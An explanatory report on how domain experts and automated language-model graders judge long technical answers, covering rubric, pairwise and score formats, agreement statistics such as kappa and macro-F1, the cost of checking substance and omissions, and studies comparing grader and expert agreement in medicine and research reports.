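# How Domain Experts and Automated Graders Judge Long Technical Answers, and What Careful Checking Costs

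## What graders of long technical answers do, and how their grades are compared

AI systems now answer questions that people once took to specialists. The answers can run to several pages, such as advice about a patient's medication, a review of the research on a topic, a proof of a theorem, or a memo on a point of tax law. Developers need to know how good these answers are, both to compare systems and to train new ones. Domain experts, automated graders, or both together do the grading. A domain expert is someone trained in the question's field who could answer the question without the text under review. An automated grader is a language model prompted or trained to score answers, sometimes with search or other tools. Researchers call automated grading LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model.

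### Why an answer key does not work

Multiple-choice exams can be graded without a judge. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists other tasks like this, such as competition mathematics, where each problem has one correct final answer, and programming problems, where the code either passes its tests or fails. The paper's own tasks need a judge. One asks for an investment memo on the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for vaccines on the capital markets. The memo has to explain how the facility raised its money, what risks it faces and whether other causes could copy it. Two sound memos could choose different risks and examples and have hardly a sentence in common.

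Older automatic measures compare an answer's wording with that of a trusted text. Exact match requires the two to be identical, and ROUGE counts the words and phrases they share. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level test tasks, describes both as increasingly obsolete for long, complex outputs. Comparing wording can mislead because "the drug is safe in pregnancy" and "the drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by one word, while a good paraphrase of either sentence may share almost no words with it. Proofs add another difficulty because a correct last line can follow from a broken step. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which covers the grading of students' mathematical solutions, identifies logical validity, missing intermediate steps and partial credit as things a grader has to weigh.

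### Three grading formats

The simplest format is one overall score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks a model to rate a response to a question for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, as an expert evaluator would. The model reasons step by step, then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. Such a prompt doesn't define what a 7 means. The single number also combines qualities that a reader may want to judge separately. For example, a fluent answer with the wrong dose and a clumsy answer with the right dose could both score 6.

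Graders can avoid the problem of a scoring scale by choosing between two answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that evaluators of research reports favour this method because, where no single correct answer exists, people find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to define each quality and score it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) describe an automated grader that sees the user's request and two responses, without the names of the systems that wrote them, and returns a brief justification and a verdict of A, B or tie. It then judges the pair again in reverse order, because language models can favour an answer merely for its position. The pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts pick different systems or if either verdict is a tie.

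With many systems, comparing answers in pairs takes far more judgments than scoring each answer. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, calculate that for *n* systems and *m* questions, overall scoring takes *mn* judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes *mn*(*n* − 1). For ten systems and 100 questions, those totals are 1,000 and 9,000. Evaluators can reduce the number of comparisons by pairing every system with one fixed opponent, but they still learn only which answer won, and both may have been bad. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call preference votes coarse and hard to interpret for this kind of work.

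Their alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader marks as met or not met. For each of their law and finance questions, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and +10. Faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, have negative weights. Each criterion must test one thing, contain all the information needed to mark it, and be clear enough for most readers to mark it the same way. The score is usually the points earned as a share of the points available. For example, if a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and one fault worth −8, an answer that meets the first two criteria but also commits the fault earns 8 points out of 20, or 0.4.

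Automated graders apply rubrics in several ways. Wang and colleagues send the model the answer and a single criterion, and ask for Yes or No. They leave out the original question because their experts wrote the criteria to stand alone and the question might confuse the model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google's AI writes, also sends each criterion separately but includes the conversation; its summaries had a median of 12 criteria each. Another method is to send the whole rubric at once and ask for a verdict on every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, try both methods and treat separate judgments as the standard, citing the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the marks for the others. The grading prompt in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences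 for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead asks for a score from 1 to 10 for how well a report fits one criterion, which again leaves it uncertain what a 7 means.

In any of these formats, the grader may work with or without help. Without help, a language model can check a claim only against what it learned in training. The most common aid is a reference answer, a trusted answer to the same question. *SurveyEval* (2025), which grades machine-written literature reviews, gives its grader a human-written review of the same topic, on the reasoning that a grader with only abstract criteria tends to be too lenient about the strength of an argument and its evidence. *DEER* (2025) supplies a list of the content an expert would expect in the report, because a grader without specialist knowledge may miss a subtle error or omission even with a detailed rubric. Search is a less common aid. Wang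 and colleagues don't use it because their criteria already contain the facts to look for. The grader that Hwang and colleagues examine judges citations by reading excerpts from the cited sources and deciding whether they support the claims. When only a source's title is available, a citation can receive at most half credit.

### Surface checks, substantive checks and nuance

Whatever the format, some of a grader's checks are much shallower than others. A grader can settle a surface check from the text itself or with a single lookup. A substantive check takes more work because it requires knowledge of the subject or a reading of the source. Suppose an answer states that daily low-dose aspirin prevents heart attacks, and cites a trial. Counting the words in the answer and looking up whether a paper with that title exists are surface checks. Finding out whether the trial recorded heart attacks,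 and whether the aspirin group had fewer of them, is a substantive check.

Nuance means the qualifications on which a claim's truth depends: its scope, its conditions, the strength of the evidence, and what the writer has left out. Aspirin lowers the risk of another heart attack in people who have already had one. In healthy people the benefit is smaller, and the added risk of bleeding can outweigh it. An answer that omits "who have already had one" could cite a real trial and quote its numbers correctly but still lead a healthy reader to take a drug that may do more harm than good. Checking nuance is therefore part of checking substance, and it is difficult because the grader has to notice what the answer leaves out.

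A rubric can turn a substantive check into something close to a surface check. One criterion in *ProfBench* requires the vaccine memo to state that a breach of the facility's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating. It takes a finance professional to know that this is true and that it matters, but once the professional has written the criterion, the grader only has to find the statement in the memo. This works less well when a criterion leaves the judgment open. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which a grader can't mark without knowing how certain the evidence is, and the criterion doesn't include that information. A rubric may also have no criterion for an error that the expert didn't anticipate.

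### Measuring agreement between two graders

Researchers usually test whether an automated grader can stand in for an expert by having both grade the same answers and comparing the results. In the hypothetical example below, an expert and an automated grader each mark 100 answers as pass or fail.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Machine fails | 7 | 8 | 15 |
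| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from both: 68 plus 8, or 76%. The figure sounds respectable, but most of these answers are passes in the expert's eyes, and a machine that passed everything without reading a word would agree with the expert 75% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that raw agreement overstates a grader's power to discriminate for this reason, and they prefer Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to allow for agreement by chance:

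κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept their own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. In the example the machine passes 85% of answers and the expert 75%, so by chance both would pass 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375 of them and both would fail 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.675, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; the machine that passes everything scores exactly 0. On a common scale 0.26 counts as "fair", but McHugh, in a guide to the statistic for health researchers, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate.

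Kappa has faults of its own. Its correction for chance assumes that graders sometimes guess at random. They don't, so the correction can be too harsh, and McHugh advises reporting percent agreement alongside kappa. Kappa can also fall towards zero when one of the two grades is rare, even if the grader handles the rare cases well (*Balanced Accuracy*, 2025). For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

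Of the 25 answers in the table that the expert failed, the machine passed 17, or about two in three. If the purpose of grading is to stop bad answers from reaching patients or clients, this figure is more useful than either statistic, and the 76% agreement rate doesn't show it. The opposite mistake is less common here. The machine failed 7 of the 75 answers that the expert passed, a false alarm rate of about 9% if the expert was right about all of them.

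Many rubric studies report macro-F1, which partly accounts for both mistakes. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each grade. The F1 score for a grade combines the share of the machine's verdicts of that grade that the expert agrees with and the share of the expert's verdicts of that grade that the machine matches. In the example, F1 is 0.85 for passes and 0.40 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.625.

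### Single answers and whole systems

All of these figures describe answer-level agreement, which compares the graders one answer at a time. Some studies measure agreement in finer detail. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for systems that produce data visualisations, measures it on each rubric item as well as on each completed task. For system-level agreement, which is coarser, researchers average each system's grades over many answers, rank the systems by those averages, and compare the machine's ranking with the expert's.

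The usual statistic for comparing two graders' rankings of systems is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of systems that both graders put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment if there are ties. Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Nine systems make 36 pairs. If the graders disagree about 2 of them, tau is 0.89, and if they disagree about 6, it is 0.67. Han and Kim note of these two values that the drop looks modest but means four more pairs in the wrong order.

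A grader can rank systems correctly while misjudging many individual answers. Suppose the 100 answers in the table all came from one system, and that for a second system the expert passes 60 answers out of 100 and the machine passes 70. The machine's pass rate is ten points too high for both systems, and it missed most of the first system's failures, yet it ranks the two systems just as the expert does. Errors that shift every system's average equally don't affect the ranking, but errors that favour one system can, for instance when a grader gives higher grades to answers from a model in its own family. System-level agreement may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but someone relying on a single answer needs that answer to be graded correctly.

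### Agreeing with an expert and being right

None of these statistics has an obvious pass mark because experts also disagree with one another, so the usual standard for an automated grader is expert-expert agreement, meaning how often two domain experts give the same grade. Where several people have rated the same item, Rao and Callison-Burch use a similar measure, scoring each rater against the average of the others, much as they score the machine. How close automated graders come to expert-expert agreement varies a good deal with the subject and the format.

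Reaching the yardstick would still not show that a grader is correct, because agreement only compares two opinions. McHugh quotes Cohen's remark that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments." Consistency shows even less. As Norman and colleagues observe, a grader that always prefers whichever of two answers it sees first will repeat its verdicts perfectly without having judged anything. Experts also make mistakes, since they may be tired, grade outside their narrow specialty, or miss a line. Some of the 17 answers that only the machine passed could therefore be sound, and the table would count the expert's errors as the machine's. The 68 answers that both graders passed may contain errors that neither noticed, and those answers still count as agreement.

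## Why checking substance takes more work than checking the surface

Two graders are more likely to miss the same error when finding it takes a lot of work. Suppose an AI system is asked how to prevent relapse, and its answer includes the sentence "Drug X halves relapse in adults (Smith 2021)". The drug, the paper and the details below are invented. A grader could check this sentence in seven ways, listed from least work to most.

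1. The paper exists. The grader searches for it in a bibliographic database, which takes seconds and no medical knowledge.
2. Its details match. The grader compares the authors, year, title and journal in the answer's reference list with the database record.
3. It is on the topic. The grader reads the title and abstract, and has to know enough to recognise Drug X under its chemical name.
4. The number appears in it. The grader needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall. Smith may never use the word "halves" and may instead report that 40% of patients relapsed on placebo and 20% on the drug.
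5. The scope matches. The methods section shows that Smith enrolled only severe cases and followed them for 12 weeks, but the answer refers to adults in general and sets no time limit. To judge how much this matters, the grader has to know whether milder cases respond in the same way and whether most relapses come after 12 weeks.
6. Later trials agree. Nothing in a 2021 paper can reveal that a larger trial in 2024 found a much smaller effect. The grader has to search the literature, read several papers and decide which deserve more weight.
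7. Nothing essential is missing. Perhaps Drug X can damage the liver, so patients need regular blood tests, and the answer doesn't mention them. The grader has no passage to look up and has to know what a sound answer would contain.

The first two are surface checks. To check the topic and the number, the grader has to open the source, but the work is mostly matching words and figures. The last three checks need knowledge of the field. Citation errors fall into much the same levels, depending on how much effort they take to find.

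Like the earlier claim about aspirin, the sentence can pass the first four checks and still mislead a reader. Even if an easy check shows that Smith's paper doesn't exist, the claim about Drug X may still be true, so the grader has to look for other evidence.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

Omissions are hard to find because the grader has nothing on the page to challenge. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument about answer keys written by language models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. A reviewer can see a wrong entry and question it, but to notice a missing one, the reviewer has to redo the writer's work of figuring out what the key should contain. The researchers planted both kinds of error in keys for simple tasks, such as picking out the words on a list that contain a double letter. Models that reviewed the keys detected wrong entries six to seven times as often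 as missing ones.

Step-by-step reasoning can help a model write such keys. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before writing its lists, the lists became almost as accurate as its judgments of single words. The reasoning let it apply the rule to each word in turn. But no comparable rule generates everything a patient needs to know about Drug X.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar gap in medicine. They gave automated graders the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note based on it, then compared the scores of flawed notes with those of intact versions. Across eight grader designs, the graders ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted. Chance would give 50%. Rewording the prompt and taking repeated votes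 helped little. The graders improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6%. The best of the original scoring designs flagged 8% at about the same false alarm rate.

Listing the facts first amounts to writing the answer before grading it. Even with this extra work, the method missed more than six in ten of the flawed notes. The task was also easier than grading medical advice, because the transcript contained every fact the grader needed. A grader of the Drug X answer would have to list the facts from memory or the literature.

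A grader who can construct the answer won't necessarily do so. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, some with whole categories of causes removed. People, including experienced garage mechanics, were quite insensitive to what was missing. In a later experiment of this kind, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less misled by the missing categories, though they still didn't adjust fully.

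Some evidence suggests that omissions are not especially hard for human experts to catch. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) examined AI answers to questions about scholarly work, and all ten experts in the study identified some form of incompleteness without prompting. The study concluded that subtle omissions could do as much harm as major ones because the answer still looks informative enough.

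### How small error rates add up

A long answer may contain dozens of claims like the one about Drug X. If it makes 40 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. More than half of such answers would therefore contain at least one error. If errors cluster, as when one misread trial affects several sentences, more answers will be free of error, but those with errors will have more of them on average.

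Suppose exactly one of the 40 claims is wrong, and it cites a real paper that doesn't support it. The table compares three ways to look for the error, assuming a lookup takes 20 seconds, reading the source takes 6 minutes, and the reader always recognises the error.

| Method | Time | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| Look up all 40 citations | 13 minutes | 0% |
| Read the sources for 5 claims chosen at random | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
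| Read the sources for all 40 claims | 4 hours | 100% |

The middle figure is 5 divided by 40. For a 90% chance of finding the error, the grader would have to read the sources for 36 of the 40 claims. The times are illustrative, and 6 minutes is short for a claim that depends on later trials.

Sampling works much better for judging a system than for judging one answer. Suppose a grader spends 50 hours checking 500 claims, five from each of 100 answers. At a 2% error rate, the grader would find about 10 errors, which is enough to distinguish this system from one that gets 10% of its claims wrong. But the other 3,500 claims would contain about 70 more errors, and the grader wouldn't know which answers they were in. Checking a sample of written claims also can't reveal what the writer left out.

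### Answers as credence goods

A patient who asks about Drug X usually can't check the substance of the answer before acting on it, and may not find out afterwards whether it was good. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, such as restaurant meals, which they can judge once they have tried them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, which was the right treatment only if the organ was diseased, and the patient can't tell that from having recovered.

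*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the buyer of such a service observes only whether the problem is gone. A driver whose car starts again doesn't know whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. A patient who takes Drug X and stays well may be one of the 60% who wouldn't have relapsed on placebo, and a patient who relapses may still have taken the best drug available. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a technical answer was correct.

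Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. Any customer can then see that the mechanic changed the part, but only someone who knows how to inspect it can tell whether it needed changing. A citation protects a reader in much the same way. Anyone can confirm that a cited clinical trial exists, but only someone who knows how to read one can tell whether it supports the claim.

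The problem may disappear if customers can make the diagnosis themselves, as a patient with medical training sometimes can. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to have one of seven major operations. Physicians and their relatives may differ from other people in their health or attitude to surgery, but the direction of the gap fits the theory.

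In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes the same difference between how experts and novices judge an expert's claims. An expert can compare the claims with their own knowledge of the subject, while a novice has to use indirect evidence. Similarly, a juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. A grader who only confirms that citations exist is also using indirect evidence.

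The economic theory of credence goods is mostly about fraud, and that part applies less well to language models. In the standard model, as *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes it, a self-interested expert unrestrained by rules always provides the cheap treatment and charges the high price. A language model that misreports Smith's trial may have no such motive, but its error is as hard for the reader to detect as a dishonest one.

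### The argument that checking is easier than producing

Many AI researchers start from the idea that checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Web research can work the same way if the question has one short answer that must meet a list of conditions, because the checker can test the proposed answer directly. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured this by counting the searches and other tool calls that models made. Checking was easier than finding the answer on most tasks, and the gap grew with difficulty.

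*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for open-ended mathematics. Three models attempted hard problems and then graded the steps of their own solutions. Each model consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. But a model that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps it had got right, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows only that the models graded better than they would have by approving every step, so it is weaker evidence that checking is easy than it may appear.

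*The Future of Facts* (2026) separates two reasons why checking can be easier than producing. One concerns memory, since people recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it. The other concerns computation, since many problems have solutions that are quick to test but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. The P versus NP question in computer science asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

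The advantage can shrink or reverse when many answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a writer needs to find only one good answer, but a checker has to judge whatever the writer submits. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be much harder to tell whether two large networks drawn by someone else differ in structure. Similarly, the writer of a medical answer can keep to claims that are easy to support, while the grader has to check whichever claims the writer chose.

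Wei's essay also includes exceptions, tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking a data-processing program can take as long as writing it, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing whether it benefits people in general would take years. Checking a long technical answer is more like checking the statements in an essay than checking a sudoku solution.

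The comparison also depends on who writes the answer. A careful human author reads Smith's paper before citing it, so a reviewer who reads it too repeats only part of the author's work. A language model can write the sentence without opening the paper, which leaves the reviewer to do the first reading. The software researcher Martin Monperrus writes that AI can generate an academic paper in minutes, while each submission takes up hours of reviewers' time.

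Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Looking up citations is fast and easy to repeat at scale, but the results only loosely track the quality of a medical answer. A specialist who reads the trials judges quality more accurately, but may need hours and may disagree with another specialist.

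Preparation can make later checks quicker. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a competition problem and a set of tests for a program. Rubrics and machine-checked proofs work in the same way, and the program that checks a proof "cannot be flattered" (*Proof-Carrying Cognition*, 2026). But someone has to do the preparation, and any mistake in it affects every answer graded afterwards. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for programming problems. Models that were fairly good at judging whether a given program was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the tests imposed requirements that weren't in the problem.

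Checking is also easier when someone else has already found the error. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that it is much easier to confirm a bug that another model has pointed out than to find it in a large body of code. Likewise, a physician could confirm in a minute that the liver warning was missing once someone had mentioned it, but could not necessarily confirm as quickly that nothing else was missing. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) concludes that checking is not always easier than producing, and that false claims are easy to catch when they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict the cited evidence or a well-indexed fact. A grader who had Smith's paper open could catch the wrong scope in the Drug X sentence this way, but would need knowledge from outside both the answer and its source to know about the later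 trial and the liver warning.

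## How often automated graders agree with domain experts

When experts and automated graders judge the same AI-written answers, the grader usually agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert does. That is a good record, given how much work a substantive check takes. Agreement rates vary widely, from 43% to 84% within one study that used a single grader model. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the graders had to decide and how often two experts agreed about it.

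### Choosing the better answer

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their own field, with one answer in each pair from GPT-4o and the other from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 made the same comparisons with a prompt telling it to act as an expert in the field. It agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Without the instruction to act as an expert, GPT-4's rates were four percentage points lower in each field. GPT-4's rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests they are shares of the 25 questions. If so, the difference in each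 field is a single question.

All three models are long out of date, so the reasons for the disagreements are now more useful than the totals. Each pair of answers also came with two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate or more clearly explained. With the expert prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists on 80% of the accuracy questions but only 40% of the clarity questions. It agreed with the dietitians on 67% of the accuracy questions, 60% of the clarity questions, and only 44% of the questions about which answer better suited the individual. Each percentage is based on roughly ten comparisons, so none is reliable on its own.

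The written explanations help explain the clarity result. GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could confuse or frighten a patient. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the answers and often did not mention advice that the psychologists considered wrong or dangerous.

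Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same pairs to people with no training in either field. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time, and 76% with the expert prompt. The researchers suspect that developers tune their models on ordinary users' preferences, which would pull the models' judgments toward those preferences. High agreement with the general public is therefore poor evidence that a grader will agree with experts.

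Hwang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on research reports in 2026. They examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real questions about computer science, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each report for four qualities and averages the results:

- Answer recall is the share of the points in a rubric that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question.
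- Citation recall is the share of its claims that the attached sources fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of its citations that support their claims.

Five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, read reports from six systems. For each of 200 questions, an expert read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. This gave three pairwise judgments per question, or 600 in total, and a second expert judged the same pairs. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. The automated grader agreed with the experts on 51.6% of all pairs, and on 62.4% of the pairs where the experts agreed with each other.

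Changing the grader made little difference. When Hwang and colleagues reran the grading with other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%, with the highest figure slightly above the agreement between experts. The researchers also collected figures from similar benchmarks. On ResearchQA, the grader agreed with experts 75% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. Grader-expert agreement was higher than expert-expert agreement on DeepResearch Bench (71.3% against 68.4%) but much lower on OpenScholar (50% against 68%).

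### Ties and close contests

The 55% agreement between experts is low partly because Hwang and colleagues allowed ties, which gave every comparison three possible outcomes. Two graders choosing at random would agree a third of the time if they used all three outcomes equally often, compared with half the time if they had to pick a winner. Szymanski and colleagues made everyone pick a winner, so the difference in agreement between their 68% and the 51.6% for research reports is smaller than it appears.

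Ties also make small differences of opinion count as full disagreements. If one expert rates two reports as equal and another slightly prefers the first, the pair is scored as if they had chosen opposite winners. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for such pairs would raise expert-expert agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit alone can't explain a rise that large, because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, and half credit for all of them would bring agreement to only 77.5%. The rise still suggests that many disagreements were between a tie and a preference.

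The grader's scores are decimals, so two reports almost never get exactly the same score. The researchers therefore counted two scores as tied if they differed by less than a threshold, which they set so that the grader would tie reports about as often as the experts did. With a threshold of 0.03, for example, reports scoring 0.81 and 0.79 would tie, but reports scoring 0.81 and 0.77 would not. The grader and the experts can still tie different pairs of reports.

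The choice of systems affects the agreement rate even more than the ties do. Hwang and colleagues recalculated the rate for smaller groups of systems, using the experts' ranking to decide which systems were close in quality and which were far apart.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between grader and experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
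| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% | 83.7% |

In the last row, the grader agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with one another. This could happen even if the grader didn't weigh the individual reports. If each expert independently prefers the stronger system's report 84% of the time, and there are no ties, two experts will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. A grader that always chose the stronger system would agree with each expert 84% of the time. The results don't show whether Gemini worked this way.

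The first row is closer to a developer's choice between two good versions of a system. In that row, the grader's agreement with experts was 12 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other.

### Systems, single reports and separate qualities

Averaging over many reports brought the grader closer to the experts. Hwang and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.40 between the grader's and the experts' rankings of the six systems, against 0.25 for single reports. Most of the disagreement in the rankings came from Elicit, a commercial research assistant, which the grader placed second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rose to 0.70, and it reached 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. One misplaced system has a large effect on tau when there are only six. The researchers had put all the reports into one format to hide their origins, which they think may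 have made Elicit's reports look worse to human readers.

A grader can also match experts' overall preferences well but measure the separate qualities poorly. In a second round, experts gave their overall preference and rated recall, relevance and citations directly. Four computer scientists, whom the study calls "near-experts", did this for 20 questions in or near their fields. Then all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew very well, often from their own research, and judged the answers as "deep experts". The table gives the share of pairs on which the grader's score for each quality agreed with the experts' overall preference, and with their rating of that quality.

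| Grader's score | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

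The grader's measure of recall looks useless when compared with overall preference, but it does about as well as the other measures when compared with the experts' judgments of recall. Testing whether a grader measures coverage properly therefore requires asking experts about coverage. The result for citation precision hardly changed between the two comparisons, possibly because the experts and the grader chose different claims to check. They agreed more often in a follow-up where both judged the same claims.

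The bottom row shows that the grader matched the near-experts better than the deep experts, by about eight points. The answer-level tau for overall preference was 0.50 with near-experts and 0.25 with deep experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can estimate how a general researcher would judge a report but can't yet reproduce the judgment of someone who knows the topic thoroughly. Someone with that knowledge is also more likely to notice omissions.

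The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The two groups judged only 60 and 75 pairs, and chance would often produce an eight-point gap in samples that small. The questions also differed. However, the deep experts' round replaced Elicit, the main source of disagreement, with another system, which should have raised the grader's agreement with experts in that round. For answer relevance, the gap was reversed, with higher agreement among the deep experts.

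Experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. One expert's medals followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. A grader therefore could not match both perfectly, however well it read the reports.

### Marking medical rubrics

Automated graders agree most closely with physicians when a rubric sets the criteria in advance and the grader only has to decide whether an answer meets each one. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria marked as met and those marked as not met.

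The best-known test uses HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 with criteria written by physicians. Its developers found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more closely than physicians agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test in 2026 on 3,000 physician-graded examples and found the same result, with a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the developers refined the criteria for GPT-4.1, which may somewhat overstate its agreement with physicians. In their own test in September 2026, on a sample of HealthBench replies, three newer but inexpensive models agreed with the majority of physicians on 70% to 80% of criteria. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-5.6 Luna worst.

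*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Two separate groups of physicians, 135 in total, marked answers from 11 AI systems to the same 250 cases, which gave 82,500 decisions per group. The macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772. GPT-5.1 scored 0.759 against the physicians. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.777 without special training and 0.826 after training on about 52,000 physicians' marks on answers from other AI systems. The same cases and criteria could appear in both training and testing, so the trained grader might do less well on new cases.

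*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medical practice and tested nine grader set-ups. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, which serves the same purpose as macro-F1. Two physicians marking independently scored 0.756.

| Study | Grader | Grader and physicians | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the Citation Matter?*, HealthBench sample | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
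| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' marks | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Hisada and colleagues | GPT-6.1-Sol, lowest of nine | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, highest of nine | 0.851 | 0.756 |

The Japanese figures for physicians and graders measure different things, so the higher figure for every grader doesn't necessarily mean that the graders marked better. Hisada and colleagues compared the physicians' original marks with each other, but compared the graders with a corrected set of marks, which physicians had produced by resolving their disagreements. Two physicians who each matched the corrected marks 86% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other about 76% of the time, and the Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of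 criteria. A single physician compared with the corrected marks might therefore have done about as well as the best grader. That would still be an impressive result for Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a research group to run itself. The physicians were also revising the criteria while they marked, so unclear wording may have caused some of their disagreements.

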